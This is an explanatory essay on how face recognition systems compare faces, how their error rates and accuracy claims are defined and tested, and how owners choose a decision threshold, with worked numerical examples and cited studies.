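# What it means for a face recognition system to work, and how to specify it

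## What a face recognition system does, and what the claim that it works leaves open

Face recognition is the automated comparison of faces in images, either to confirm who someone is or to find out. People use it to unlock their phones, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, shops and police forces use it to look for people on a list, and detectives use it to identify people in security recordings. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) traces the work to the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues had a person mark the landmarks of a face by hand and a computer compare the distances between them. Takeo Kanade's 1973 doctoral thesis presented the first fully automatic system. From 2014, developers switched to deep neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples which features of an image to extract, and error rates have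 fallen steeply since.

Sellers and users of face recognition systems often say that a system "works". Whether that is true depends on several things the claim leaves out, most of which become clear when we follow a single image through the system.

### From image to decision

Suppose a camera at a border gate photographs a traveller. A detector looks for a face in the picture. If it finds one, the software aligns it by turning it upright, centring it, cropping away the rest and shrinking the result to a small square. The square is often 112 × 112 pixels, too small to show individual hairs or skin pores, however good the camera. A neural network then converts the square into a template, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a point in a space of many dimensions. Developers train the network on photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, each photograph labelled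 with the person's identity. After training, the vectors should lie close together for images of the same person and far apart for images of different people, whatever the light, pose or expression.

A comparator takes the traveller's template and the template from the passport photograph and computes a similarity score. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors a and b:

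s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Finally, if the score is at or above a threshold set by the system's owner, the system reports a match and the gate opens.

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) describes a typical research pipeline, in which one program detects the face, a second takes over where the first fails, and the faces are compared by cosine similarity. Changing an early step, such as the detector, can change the score for the same two photographs. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of overlap between training data and test data, therefore warns that its thresholds do not carry over to another detector or crop size.

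Each developer picks its own scale for the score, which is not a probability, although operators sometimes read it as a "percentage match". In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave 0.4118, a strong match on its scale. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave 0.562, a failed match on its scale, and an algorithm from Idemia gave 6803.72, a strong match. A low score is also ambiguous, because the photographs may show different people or one of them may be blurred.

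### Three modes of use

The border gate performs verification, or one-to-one comparison: the traveller claims an identity, and the system compares one new image with one stored image.

In identification, or one-to-many search, the system compares the new image, the probe, with a gallery of enrolled people, without a claimed identity to check. If the search has a threshold, it returns only the gallery entries that score at or above that threshold, and often there are none. Aircraft boarding and cameras that check passers-by against a watchlist both work this way.

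Detectives mostly use search without a threshold. The system ranks the gallery by similarity and returns a fixed-length list for a human to review. Grother illustrates the difference with one search whose eight best candidates score 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the first candidate instead of all eight. Without a threshold, it would return eight candidates even if the person in the probe had never been in the gallery, because it always returns the eight most similar faces. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) calls this kind of ranking "closed retrieval" because it assumes that the person is in the gallery.

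Some searches combine a threshold with human review. Grother describes a search in the style of Clearview AI, a company whose face search the police use. A threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the investigator lowers it to 42 and gets two leads for human comparison.

### The error rates

Each mode has its own errors, and ISO's standard *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) distinguishes between them. The counts below are invented for illustration.

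A mated comparison compares two images of the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated comparisons that score below the threshold. If 10,000 mated comparisons produce 150 such scores, the FNMR is 1.5 percent. A non-mated comparison compares images of two different people, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated comparisons that score at or above the threshold. If a million non-mated comparisons produce 100 such scores, the FMR is 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000. The FMR also depends on which people the tester pairs. Random pairing makes the system look better because it includes people who are easy to tell apart, such as a young man and an old woman, so NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* calls for pairs of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity.

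For searches with a threshold, the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them at or above the threshold. If 500 enrolled people walk past and the system misses 15, the FNIR is 3 percent. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone. A search that returns three wrong names counts once. If 4,000 strangers walk past and 8 of them trigger an alert, the FPIR is 0.2 percent.

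FPIR depends on the size of the gallery, because every enrolled face is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent and the gallery holds N people, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is close to N × FMR when that product is small.

Grother applies this formula to a casino that has enrolled 500 known cheats and runs an algorithm at an FMR of one in a million. The FPIR is 500 × 0.000001, or 1 in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, five of them trigger a false alert. The formula is a rough guide, because some search algorithms keep their FPIR nearly constant as the gallery grows and FMR differs between groups of people.

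The National Academies point out that if a search always returns a list, the software's FPIR is necessarily 100 percent. The identification then depends on the reviewer, who may pick a wrong face from the list or pass over the right one.

Failure to acquire comes before all of these. It occurs when the system finds no usable face and so makes no comparison. The same event at registration is called failure to enrol. Suppose 1,000 genuine travellers use a gate. The camera gets no usable face from 30 of them, and 10 of the remaining 970 comparisons fall below the threshold. The FNMR is 10 in 970, about 1 percent, but the gate stays closed for 40 of the 1,000 travellers, or 4 percent. A supplier can lower its FNMR by rejecting more poor images.

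Older documents use the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection", which both depend on what the person is claiming. The trade publication Biometric Update gives the example of an applicant who truthfully says they have never registered and is rejected because of a false match. NIST notes that the ISO standard uses false acceptance and false rejection rates only for whole transactions, in which a person may get several attempts.

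FMR and FNMR trade off against each other. For example, a test might have ten mated comparisons, with scores of 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.63, 0.55 and 0.41, and ten non-mated comparisons, with two scores of 0.58 and 0.47 and the rest below 0.40.

| Threshold | False non-matches (of 10) | False matches (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
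| 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 18 |

The error trade-off curve plots the two error rates against each other for every possible threshold. Each point on it is one setting of the same system. Raising the threshold moves the system along the curve, towards fewer false matches and more false non-matches. Only a better algorithm or better images can lower both rates at once. Testers usually draw the false match axis on a logarithmic scale, because the rates of practical interest run down to one in a million. Searches have a similar curve, with FPIR and FNIR on the axes. Owners usually choose a point on the curve by fixing the false positive rate they will accept.

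### Why "99% accurate" has no fixed meaning

At all three thresholds in the table the system is right 18 times out of 20, so a vendor could advertise it as 90 percent accurate at each. At 0.40 both errors are impostors let in, while at 0.60 both are genuine users turned away. Accuracy also depends on the mix of people the system sees. If 10 of 10,000 passers-by are on a watchlist, a camera that never raises an alert is correct for 99.9 percent of them.

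A system's false alert rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per face scanned or per alert. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. That is a false alert rate of about 0.0003 percent per face, but 100 percent per alert. POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts London's Metropolitan Police got in 2024–25 at a threshold of 0.6 were true, or 99.5 percent. Neither force's figures count the people on the watchlist whom the system missed. The UK government's table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists three days at the port of Holyhead with 2,038 faces, no alerts and an "incorrect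 alert rate" of 0, but any system that raises no alerts would be given that rate, even if it missed everyone on the watchlist.

Facewatch, which supplies watchlist cameras to British shops, advertises 99.98 percent accuracy. Carroll (2026) reported in *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* that the company sent over 50,000 alerts in one month, and that staff had confronted innocent customers. Dix asked in *Facial recognition* what the percentage could mean. If it is the share of alerts that are correct, 50,000 alerts include about ten false ones. If it is the share of innocent shoppers who pass without an alert, a million innocent shoppers produce 200 false alerts, no matter how few thieves come in. It could also be the share of listed offenders whom the system catches, in which case it doesn't measure how often the system flags innocent people.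 According to Biometric Update, the figure covers two algorithms plus human review, so it doesn't describe the software alone.

### Robustness

A system is robust if its error rates stay within stated limits when the people, the images or the attackers change. The definition includes both the limits and the range of change. Suppose an operator tolerates a false non-match rate of 2 percent, and the system, at one fixed threshold, reaches 0.8 percent at noon, 1.7 percent at dusk and 9 percent at night. By that limit, it is robust to the change from noon to dusk but not to the change from noon to night. The operator also needs a limit on false matches, because a system that accepts everyone turns no genuine traveller away but admits every impostor.

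A fixed threshold can fail badly outside the conditions it was set for. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) tested ways of deciding whether the person in a probe is in the gallery. The best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519 across scenarios, almost entirely because of probe image quality. When the threshold came from images of a different quality, the system recognised as few as 0.6 to 1.7 percent of the people who were in the gallery, and accuracy fell by up to 49.4 percentage points. The galleries were far smaller than operational ones, and it is unclear whether image quality would dominate as much at full scale.

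### What the bare claim omits

Grother answers the question of how accurate face recognition is with a list of conditions. A search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is "not more than X years old", nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. He does not give a value for X. He adds caveats about twins, attacks, demographics and the details of the application. Someone who says only "this system works" has specified none of this.

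The claim that a face recognition system works leaves open which people it works for. Current algorithms cannot tell identical twins apart, and they account for about 0.4 percent of US births. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh, Berg et al., 2007), for years a standard benchmark, contains very few children, no babies and hardly anyone over 80, according to its home page, which also cautions that results on verification are a poor guide to results on search. A high score on this benchmark supports a claim about comparing pairs of photos of the adults it contains.

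The claim that a face recognition system works does not specify which images it works on. Systems work within a capture envelope, a range of pose, light, resolution, blur and covering of the face, and fail outside it. The National Academies give an example from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. NIST used 2023 algorithms to search for the bomber in a gallery of 12 million people that included a portrait of him. Every algorithm found him from one of the investigators' pictures, although it was blurred and his chin was hidden. None found him in the same gallery from another picture, which was more blurred, had a shadow and was taken from above.

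The ordinary error rates also leave out attackers. ISO's testing standard expressly excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system. An FMR of one in a million applies to strangers who aren't trying to pass as someone else. It doesn't measure how often impersonation succeeds, such as when someone holds up a photograph of the victim, and an FNMR doesn't measure how often people avoid a match by disguising themselves (dodging).

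The claim doesn't specify the threshold or how much error the owner will tolerate at that threshold. Government users typically ask for a false negative rate below 5 percent at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent or lower, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). A system that meets this requirement can still be useless to the casino, because with 500 people enrolled, it would flag roughly four in ten innocent visitors at a false match rate of 0.1 percent.

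It is often unclear whether "this system" includes the person who looks at the candidates. Grother's formula for police investigations is "system = algorithm + human". The National Academies note that the reviewer may have no training and little time. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* adds that how well reviewers catch false positives depends on which algorithm produced them and how strictly the owner has configured it. Multiplying the software's error rate by the staff's, each measured in a separate test, therefore does not necessarily give the error rate of the two together.

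## Turning the claim into a statement that a test can refute

A claim about a face recognition system becomes testable once it names the people and images it covers, the threshold, and the error rates it allows. For verification, the general form is:

For every group g in G and every image condition c in C,

FMR(g, c, T) ≤ α and FNMR(g, c, T) ≤ β, with confidence 1 − δ.

G is a list of groups of people, such as women over 65, and C is a list of image conditions, such as "indoors, facing the camera". Together they form the domain of the specification. If G contains only adults, the specification doesn't cover the system's performance on children. T is the threshold at which the owner will run the system, α and β are the error limits, and δ is the accepted risk that a system that exceeds a limit passes the test. For a search, FPIR and FNIR replace FMR and FNMR, and the specification also fixes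 the gallery size. Failures to acquire and deliberate attacks need separate limits because FMR and FNMR don't include them.

The specification also has to define what counts as one trial, since many systems let a user try again. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) considers a system that allows three attempts. It rejects a genuine user only if all three attempts fail, but it accepts an impostor if any attempt falsely matches. If the attempts are independent, the impostor's chance of being accepted is about three times the FMR, as in a search of a three-person gallery.

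A test of such a statement can support it, refute it, or leave it undecided. From a sample of comparisons, the tester calculates a confidence interval, a range that will contain the true error rate in, say, 95 percent of tests. If the FNMR limit is 2 percent and the test has 1,000 independent mated comparisons, ten errors give an interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, which is below the limit and supports the claim. Forty errors give 3.0 to 5.4 percent, which is above the limit and refutes it. Fifteen errors give 0.9 to 2.5 percent, which includes the limit, so the test was too small to settle the claim.

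The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, already certifies products against a specification of this kind. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024) covers software that compares a live face with the photograph on an identity document. At the stricter of two levels, the false accept rate must be under 1 in 3,000 and, for one type of reference image, the false reject rate must be under 5 in 100. Both limits apply to the upper end of an 80 percent confidence interval, so a measured rate just under the limit is not enough. The supplier chooses the threshold but must keep it fixed for both rates. Otherwise, the supplier could meet the false accept limit at a strict threshold and the false reject limit at a lenient one.

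Apple's claim for Face ID, which Grother quotes, has only part of this form. Apple gives a false match rate of about one in a million and adds that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and higher still with a mask. Apple gives no figure for those groups in that passage, so no test could refute the claim for them.

### Every group, or the average

Suppose a specification limits the false match rate to 1 in 10,000, and a tester runs a million comparisons between strangers, always pairing people from the same group.

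| | Comparisons | False matches | FMR | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900,000 | 45 | 0.5 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Group B | 100,000 | 40 | 4 in 10,000 | No |
| Both together | 1,000,000 | 85 | 0.85 in 10,000 | Yes |

The system passes if the limit applies on average but fails if the limit applies to every group, because strangers in group B match each other four times as often as the limit allows.

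The average also depends on the mix of people. At an airport where half the comparisons came from group B, the same software at the same threshold would have an average FMR of 2.25 in 10,000 and would fail. If every group meets the limit, any mix of the groups does too, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. An owner who moves a system from one city to another therefore needs the "for every" version, or a new test.

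Real differences can be much larger than those in the table. Grother reports results for one algorithm at a threshold with a nominal FMR of 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the FMR was about 1 in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

Even a "for every group" limit applies to an average over the people in each group, and a few of them may account for most of the errors. Mansfield and Wayman recommend averaging over users rather than attempts, since heavy users and people who need several tries would otherwise dominate the result. A limit on each person's error rate is rarely testable, because nobody can photograph each traveller often enough to measure a small rate.

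How finely the specification divides people therefore matters. The FIDO Alliance offers an optional test in which the false reject rate must stay under 6 percent in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin tone groups. The limit applies to these eight groups, not to the 18 combinations of age, gender and skin tone, so a system could pass while rejecting older women with dark skin far more than 6 percent of the time. The test also leaves out false accepts. For attempts to fool the document-checking software with a fake face, the Alliance sets both a limit for each type of fake and an overall limit. No single type may succeed more than 7 percent of the time, and the success rate across all attempts must be below 4 percent.

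### Three definitions of correct behaviour

For some software, a specification can define the right output by a formula. A sorting program, for example, must return the same items in ascending order, and a second program can check that it did. Nobody has a formula that correctly determines from two arrays of pixels whether they show the same person. The answer depends on who stood in front of the camera, and the pixels do not always contain enough information to tell. Identical twins can produce nearly the same array, while one person produces very different arrays at noon and at dusk, or at age 20 and age 50. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) notes that developers use machine learning for vision tasks precisely because they cannot specify those tasks clearly. Any definition of correct behaviour therefore has to get the right answers from a source other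 than a formula.

A statistical limit sets the error rates that a face recognition system may not exceed. The tester compares the system's decisions with records of who sat for each photograph and calculates the error rates. The sample can include any variation that occurs in real photographs, such as ageing, haircuts and bad light. But the result applies only to people and images like those in the sample, and it does not predict which pairs of photographs the system will get wrong. A single error does not refute the claim, because the limit allows some errors.

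**Local robustness** starts from one image for which the right answer is known and extends that answer to all the images near it. Let h(a, b) be the system's decision about images a and b, let d be a measure of the distance between two images, and let r be a radius. The system is locally robust at the pair (a, b) if

h(a′, b) = h(a, b) for every image a′ with d(a, a′) ≤ r.

In words, no image within distance r of a changes the decision. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, turn this into a rate for a whole population of pairs. If y is the right answer for a pair, their measure is

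P( there is no a′ with d(a, a′) < r and h(a′, b) ≠ y ).

An unaltered image is at distance 0 from itself, so a pair that the system already gets wrong counts as a failure.

The distance can measure the largest change to any pixel value or a physical change. Zhang and Sun's examples of physical changes are glasses that cover at most 5 or 10 percent of the image and distortion of at most 10 or 15 degrees. A tester would report four numbers, one for each limit, because a system that works on faces with glasses may still fail on distorted images.

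Checking every neighbour is impossible. A colour image of 112 × 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If each can move by up to two steps in either direction, it has five options, so the image has about 5^37,632 neighbours, a number with more than 26,000 digits. Testers instead run a search that repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction most likely to change the decision. Finding a neighbour that changes the decision refutes local robustness for that pair, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Formal verification can prove that, but it is slow and sometimes ends without an answer. Zhang and Sun built a fixed set of altered faces that a tester can run through any system without a search. Testing with this set is more than 200 times faster than the methods they compared it with, but it gives an estimate rather than a proof.

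Local robustness relies on the assumption that a small change to an image never changes who is in it. That is reasonable when r is small, but r cannot be made large enough to cover ordinary variation. Suppose image a shows Ann, image c shows Beth, and they are less than 2r apart. The image halfway between them is then within r of both. When the system compares that image with Ann's passport photograph, it must report a match because the image is within r of a, and no match because it is within r of c. No system can do both. Yet two photographs of Ann taken ten years apart may differ in almost every pixel and be much more than r apart.

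**Human-referenced requirements** cover larger changes and use people's performance to decide how large. Hu and colleagues measured visual change on a scale from 0, for changes that are invisible or improve the image, to 1. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. The images had one of eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness. For each kind, the researchers looked for the amount of change t at which people's accuracy fell significantly. They then required of the software that

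accuracy on images changed by at most t ≥ accuracy on the original images.

For frost, t was 0.84. A second requirement can be tested without a record of the right answers. The share of the system's decisions that stay the same after the change must be no lower than it is for barely changed images. For this requirement, the limit for frost was 0.91.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but this does not show that all 13 violate them. When the researchers added noise to the images, the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61 points, so the test could not establish whether noise reduces that model's accuracy.

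A version for faces would need new experiments, in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person. One set of experiments might not be enough for every camera. When Hu and colleagues repeated theirs with low-resolution images, the first limit for frost dropped from 0.84 to 0.61. Human performance can also be too low a standard, because algorithms can search more faces than any person could look through. Algorithms from about 2023 found Grother's 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people by searching with a 2014 photograph in which his head was turned 60 degrees.

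Statistical limits should form the core of a face recognition specification, because only they cover the full variety of photographs of one person. Local robustness requirements can supplement them where an attacker might compute a small change to an image, and human-referenced experiments can help decide which conditions belong in the list C.

### How large a test has to be

ISO/IEC 19795-1, the source of the error definitions above, is the international standard for testing statistical limits. It sets out how to design a test, what to record and how to report the results. ISO lists checking whether a system meets specified performance requirements as one of the standard's purposes. Whoever writes the specification supplies the limits, as the FIDO Alliance does. ISO has marked the 2021 edition for revision and has a draft of the next one.

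Mansfield and Wayman distinguish three kinds of test. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on a fixed collection of stored images, so others can repeat it exactly. A scenario evaluation tests a complete system, including the camera, on volunteers in a simulated setting. An operational evaluation measures the system where it is in use, with its real users, but the tester often can't establish who each person was, and so can't be sure which decisions were wrong.

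In all three, the size of the test limits what it can show. Suppose a system's true FMR is p and a tester runs n independent non-mated comparisons. The chance of seeing no false match at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest FMR that is still plausible after an error-free test, we set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

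The rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate when a test of n independent comparisons produces no errors. If the true rate were above 3/n, an error-free test would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so 3/n is an upper bound with 95 percent confidence. After 300 independent comparisons without an error, the bound is 1 percent. To support an FMR limit of one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million independent comparisons with no false matches. With one false match, the tester needs about 4.7 million comparisons, and with two, about 6.3 million.

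At 80 percent confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 1.6, which helps to explain the FIDO Alliance's limit of 1 in 3,000. A note beside the limit refers to a test with 100 people. They form 4,950 pairs, and 1.6/4,950 is about 1 in 3,100. A test of that size could not have shown that a system met a much stricter limit.

A system can meet a limit and still fail the test. If its true FMR is one in 10 million, ten times better than a limit of one in a million, it still has a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false match in 3 million comparisons. This is why the FIDO Alliance expects suppliers to build systems considerably stricter than its requirements.

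The rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate when a test produces no errors. To estimate the rate itself, testers use the rule of 30, which Mansfield and Wayman credit to George Doddington. If a test produces at least 30 errors, we can be 90 percent confident that the true rate is within 30 percent of the observed one. The number of errors typically varies by about its square root, and the margin for 90 percent confidence is 1.645 times that, so with 30 errors the relative margin is 1.645/√30, or 0.30. If 3,000 genuine users produce 30 false non-matches, the FNMR is 1 percent and the true rate is probably between 0.7 and 1.3 percent. Estimating an FMR of one in a million this precisely takes about 30 million independent comparisons.

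A NIST presentation (2015) shows how to plan a test with this rule by choosing n so that n times the target error rate equals 30. It warns against using the rule to mean "test until 30 errors appear", because the size of the test is then unknown in advance. BSI (2006), the British publication of the standard's previous edition, includes both rules in an annex on test size.

### Pairs that share people

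Photographs of 3,000 people are enough for more than three million comparisons, but those comparisons are not independent. If each person supplies one photograph, a computer can form 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 pairs, or about 4.5 million, and each person appears in 2,999 of them. A man whose face the algorithm confuses with many others, or whose photograph is badly blurred, may cause dozens of false matches. A second sample of 3,000 people might not include anyone like him, and its measured FMR could be far lower.

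By the strictest standard, in which no two comparisons share a person, 3,000 people provide only 1,500 independent pairs. If none of them produced a false match, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 500 on the false match rate. Treating all 4.5 million pairs as independent would give 1 in 1.5 million. Mansfield and Wayman still advise using all the pairs, because the overlapping ones also reduce uncertainty. Extra photographs of the same people help less, so ten comparisons from each of 100 people give less certainty than one from each of 1,000.

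Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, show how much the overlap matters. With G people who each supply the same number of images, the variance of the measured FMR is

Var = 2/(G(G − 1)) × V + 4(G − 2)/(G(G − 1)) × C.

V is the variance of the error rate for one pair of people, and C is the covariance between two pairs that share a person. If C is zero, only the first term remains, and the variance is the same as for independent pairs. But the first term shrinks as 1/G² and the second only as 1/G, so even a small covariance matters in a large test. With 3,000 people and a covariance one thousandth of V, the variance is seven times that for independent pairs, so the 4.5 million pairs carry about as much information as 640,000 independent ones.

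Testers can account for this by resampling people instead of pairs. A computer draws 3,000 people at random, with replacement, from the original 3,000, so some appear several times and about 37 percent not at all. It calculates the FMR from the pairs among the people drawn, repeats this at least a thousand times, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. If a few people cause most of the false matches, the FMR varies greatly with how often they are drawn, so the interval is wide.

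In one common version of the procedure, the computer takes every pair that includes a person it has drawn, even if it has not drawn the other person. Fogliato and colleagues proved that this version understates the uncertainty of the FMR. In a simulation with 50 people, both this version and the method that treats all pairs as independent made one of two equally accurate algorithms look worse than the other.

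Resampling also breaks down when errors are very rare. If a test produces no false match, neither does any resample, and the interval runs from zero to zero, as if the tester had proved the system perfect. Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for small proportions, with the number of comparisons replaced by an effective number:

n* = FMR × (1 − FMR) / Var.

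The method keeps n* from falling below half the number of people, which is the number of pairs with no person in common. In the study's simulations, this method came closest to the intended confidence. On a collection of police mugshots, it sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow, possibly because photographs taken on the same day share a camera and lighting, so photographs of different people are not fully independent. The study covers only one-to-one comparison and leaves intervals for searches to future work.

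### Fifty groups

Testing a limit that applies to every group requires enough data from each group. With 50 groups and an FMR limit of one in a million, the rule of three requires 3 million independent comparisons per group, or 150 million in total. Each group needs at least 2,450 people to form 3 million pairs, and 6 million people if no two pairs may share anyone. Image conditions further multiply the data needed, since 50 groups in five kinds of light make 250 combinations.

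The tester does not need a higher confidence level for each group. If the system exceeds the limit in one group, it passes that group's test at most 5 percent of the time, so it passes all 50 tests at most 5 percent of the time. But a good system also has 50 chances to fail. A system with a true FMR of one in 10 million in every group passes a single error-free test 74 percent of the time, but passes all 50 only about three times in 10 million. Larger tests solve this problem because they can allow a few errors. With about 9.2 million independent comparisons per group, or about 460 million in total, the tester can accept up to four false matches in each group, and the same system passes all 50 tests about 88 percent of the time.

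A tester who checks many groups for worse treatment may find differences that are due to chance. If each of 50 tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, two or three groups on average will seem to differ even when none does. The FIDO Alliance, which expects only about 50 people in each of its groups, chose its 6 percent limit to keep the risk of such chance findings below 5 percent.

### Wrong labels

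A larger test doesn't help if the records of who is in each photograph are wrong. One person may appear in a database under two identities, for example after giving a false name. A comparison between the two counts as non-mated, and when the system correctly reports a match, the tester records a false match. If a share q of the non-mated pairs really show one person, then

measured FMR = (1 − q) × FMR + q × (1 − FNMR).

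A perfect system, with an FMR and FNMR of zero, has a measured FMR of q, the fraction of pairs labelled as different people that actually show the same person. If five people in a set of 3,000 identities are each filed under two identities, five of the 4.5 million pairs carry the wrong label. The perfect system's measured FMR is then 1.1 in a million, so it would fail a limit of one in a million. Similarly, filing two people under one identity raises a perfect system's measured FNMR above zero.

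These errors occur in practice. In searches of 12 million mugshots, Grother finds high scores among comparisons that should be non-mated and attributes them to people with two identities and to twins and siblings. The two causes need different treatment because a match between twins really is a false match. Mansfield and Wayman define the FMR to exclude identical twins, and a specification that does the same should state the exclusion.

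Group labels can be wrong too. In the gallery that NIST uses to compare demographic groups, 0.2 percent of people have photographs with conflicting entries for sex, because of typing errors or because the sex they reported changed. NIST also has no record of ethnicity and uses country of birth instead, so a limit "for every ethnic group" cannot be tested directly with this data.

Correcting labels by hand can introduce bias. If a tester rechecks only the pairs that the system apparently got wrong, the corrections can only lower the measured error rates. Labeling mistakes that hide an error stay in the data. For example, if two similar-looking people are filed under one identity and the system wrongly matches them, the test counts the match as correct. To avoid this bias, the tester also has to recheck a random sample of the apparently correct decisions.

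## Choosing the acceptance threshold

Somebody has to choose the threshold, T, in the specification above. The algorithm determines which combinations of false matches and false non-matches are possible. The best combination depends on how much harm each error does and to whom, so Grother describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets "to implement a policy".

NIST gives several examples of how the choice of threshold depends on the use. A system that checks a pharmacist's identity before releasing drugs makes a few hundred comparisons a day, almost all of them of genuine users. A false non-match is an inconvenience, while a false match allows prescription fraud. A football stadium with a watchlist scans tens of thousands of people a day, almost none of whom are on the list. A miss lets a banned person in, and a false alert can lead staff to eject a bystander. The stadium chooses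 the threshold, but bystanders bear much of the harm from its false alerts. The dispute over British police forces' thresholds is partly about this choice.

Many owners use the threshold their supplier recommends. According to NIST, this recommendation should be based on a table of the expected FPIR for each threshold and gallery size. But developers often calculate these rates from internal trials, and the people in the trials may differ from those the owner will scan.

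### Fixing the false match rate

The usual method is to decide what false match rate (FMR) is tolerable and accept the misses that result. The tester scores a large number of non-mated comparisons and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. If there are a million scores and the tolerated FMR is 1 in 10,000, the threshold is the 100th highest score. The tester then measures the FNMR at that threshold.

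The threshold should be tested on different people from those used to set it. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), a study of how much image-processing networks reveal about identity, sets its threshold on one group of people and keeps it fixed for another. It then reports the false match rate (FMR) achieved on the second group, along with the number of false matches. The study sets a threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 if it has at least 10,000 non-mated comparisons. That minimum is very low, because with 10,000 comparisons the threshold depends on the single highest score. By the rule of 30, estimating the FMR at that threshold to within 30 percent would take about 300,000 independent comparisons.

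This method doesn't require the owner to know how many impostors there are, and it lets testers compare products at the same FMR. Both error rates have to come from the same threshold, as in the FIDO Alliance's rules. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results for one-to-one algorithms, gives false match rates at a threshold set for an overall FMR of 0.00003, but false non-match rates at a threshold set for 0.00001, so combining a figure from each table describes a setting that NIST did not test.

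This method may produce an unacceptable number of misses. When Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, tightened the target FMR from 0.1 to 0.001 percent, the FNMR rose from 0.07 to 3.7 percent on computer-generated faces with controlled changes in light and pose. On real photographs with varied lighting and expressions, where the thresholds were different, it rose from 14 to 53 percent. The specification therefore limits both errors, as do the EU's rules for the central database of its new border system.

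### Minimising the expected cost

The second method puts a price on each error. Let π be the share of comparisons in which the person is an impostor, c_FM the cost of a false match, and c_FNM the cost of a false non-match. The expected cost per comparison is

cost(T) = π × FMR(T) × c_FM + (1 − π) × FNMR(T) × c_FNM.

The owner calculates the total cost of errors at every threshold and picks the threshold with the lowest. Suppose each impostor who gets through a border gate costs €100,000, and each genuine traveller the gate turns away costs €5 of an officer's time. The table shows the total cost per million travellers at three invented thresholds.

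| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Cost if 1 in 100,000 is an impostor | Cost if 1 in 1,000 is | Cost if 1 in 20 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.1% | 0.5% | €26,000 | €125,000 | €5,024,000 |
| Middle | 0.01% | 1% | €50,000 | €60,000 | €548,000 |
| Strict | 0.001% | 3% | €150,000 | €151,000 | €193,000 |

The lenient threshold has the lowest cost when impostors are very rare, and the strict threshold has the lowest cost when they are common. The algorithm and its error rates are the same in all three columns.

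Owners rarely know the share of impostors, because successful impostors go unnoticed. The costs of errors are also hard to estimate. It is unclear what price to put on a wrongful arrest, and some errors benefit the person misidentified. NIST gives the example of a casino that mistakes a visitor for a big spender and offers them free hospitality.

The FMR in the formula can be the wrong number because it leaves out deliberate impersonation. Apila also tested morphs, portraits that blend two people's faces. At one threshold set for an FMR of 0.1 percent, 73 percent of the morphs matched even the person they resembled less. If impostors use morphs, the owner has to replace the FMR with the morphs' success rate.

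Even rough inputs are enough to work out the trade-off that a fixed false match rate implies. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, moving from the middle to the strict threshold turns away 19,980 more genuine travellers and stops 0.09 more impostors per million travellers. About 222,000 more genuine travellers are therefore turned away for each additional impostor stopped. An owner who still prefers the strict threshold should be able to explain why stopping one more impostor justifies turning away that many genuine travellers.

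### Why a threshold does not carry over

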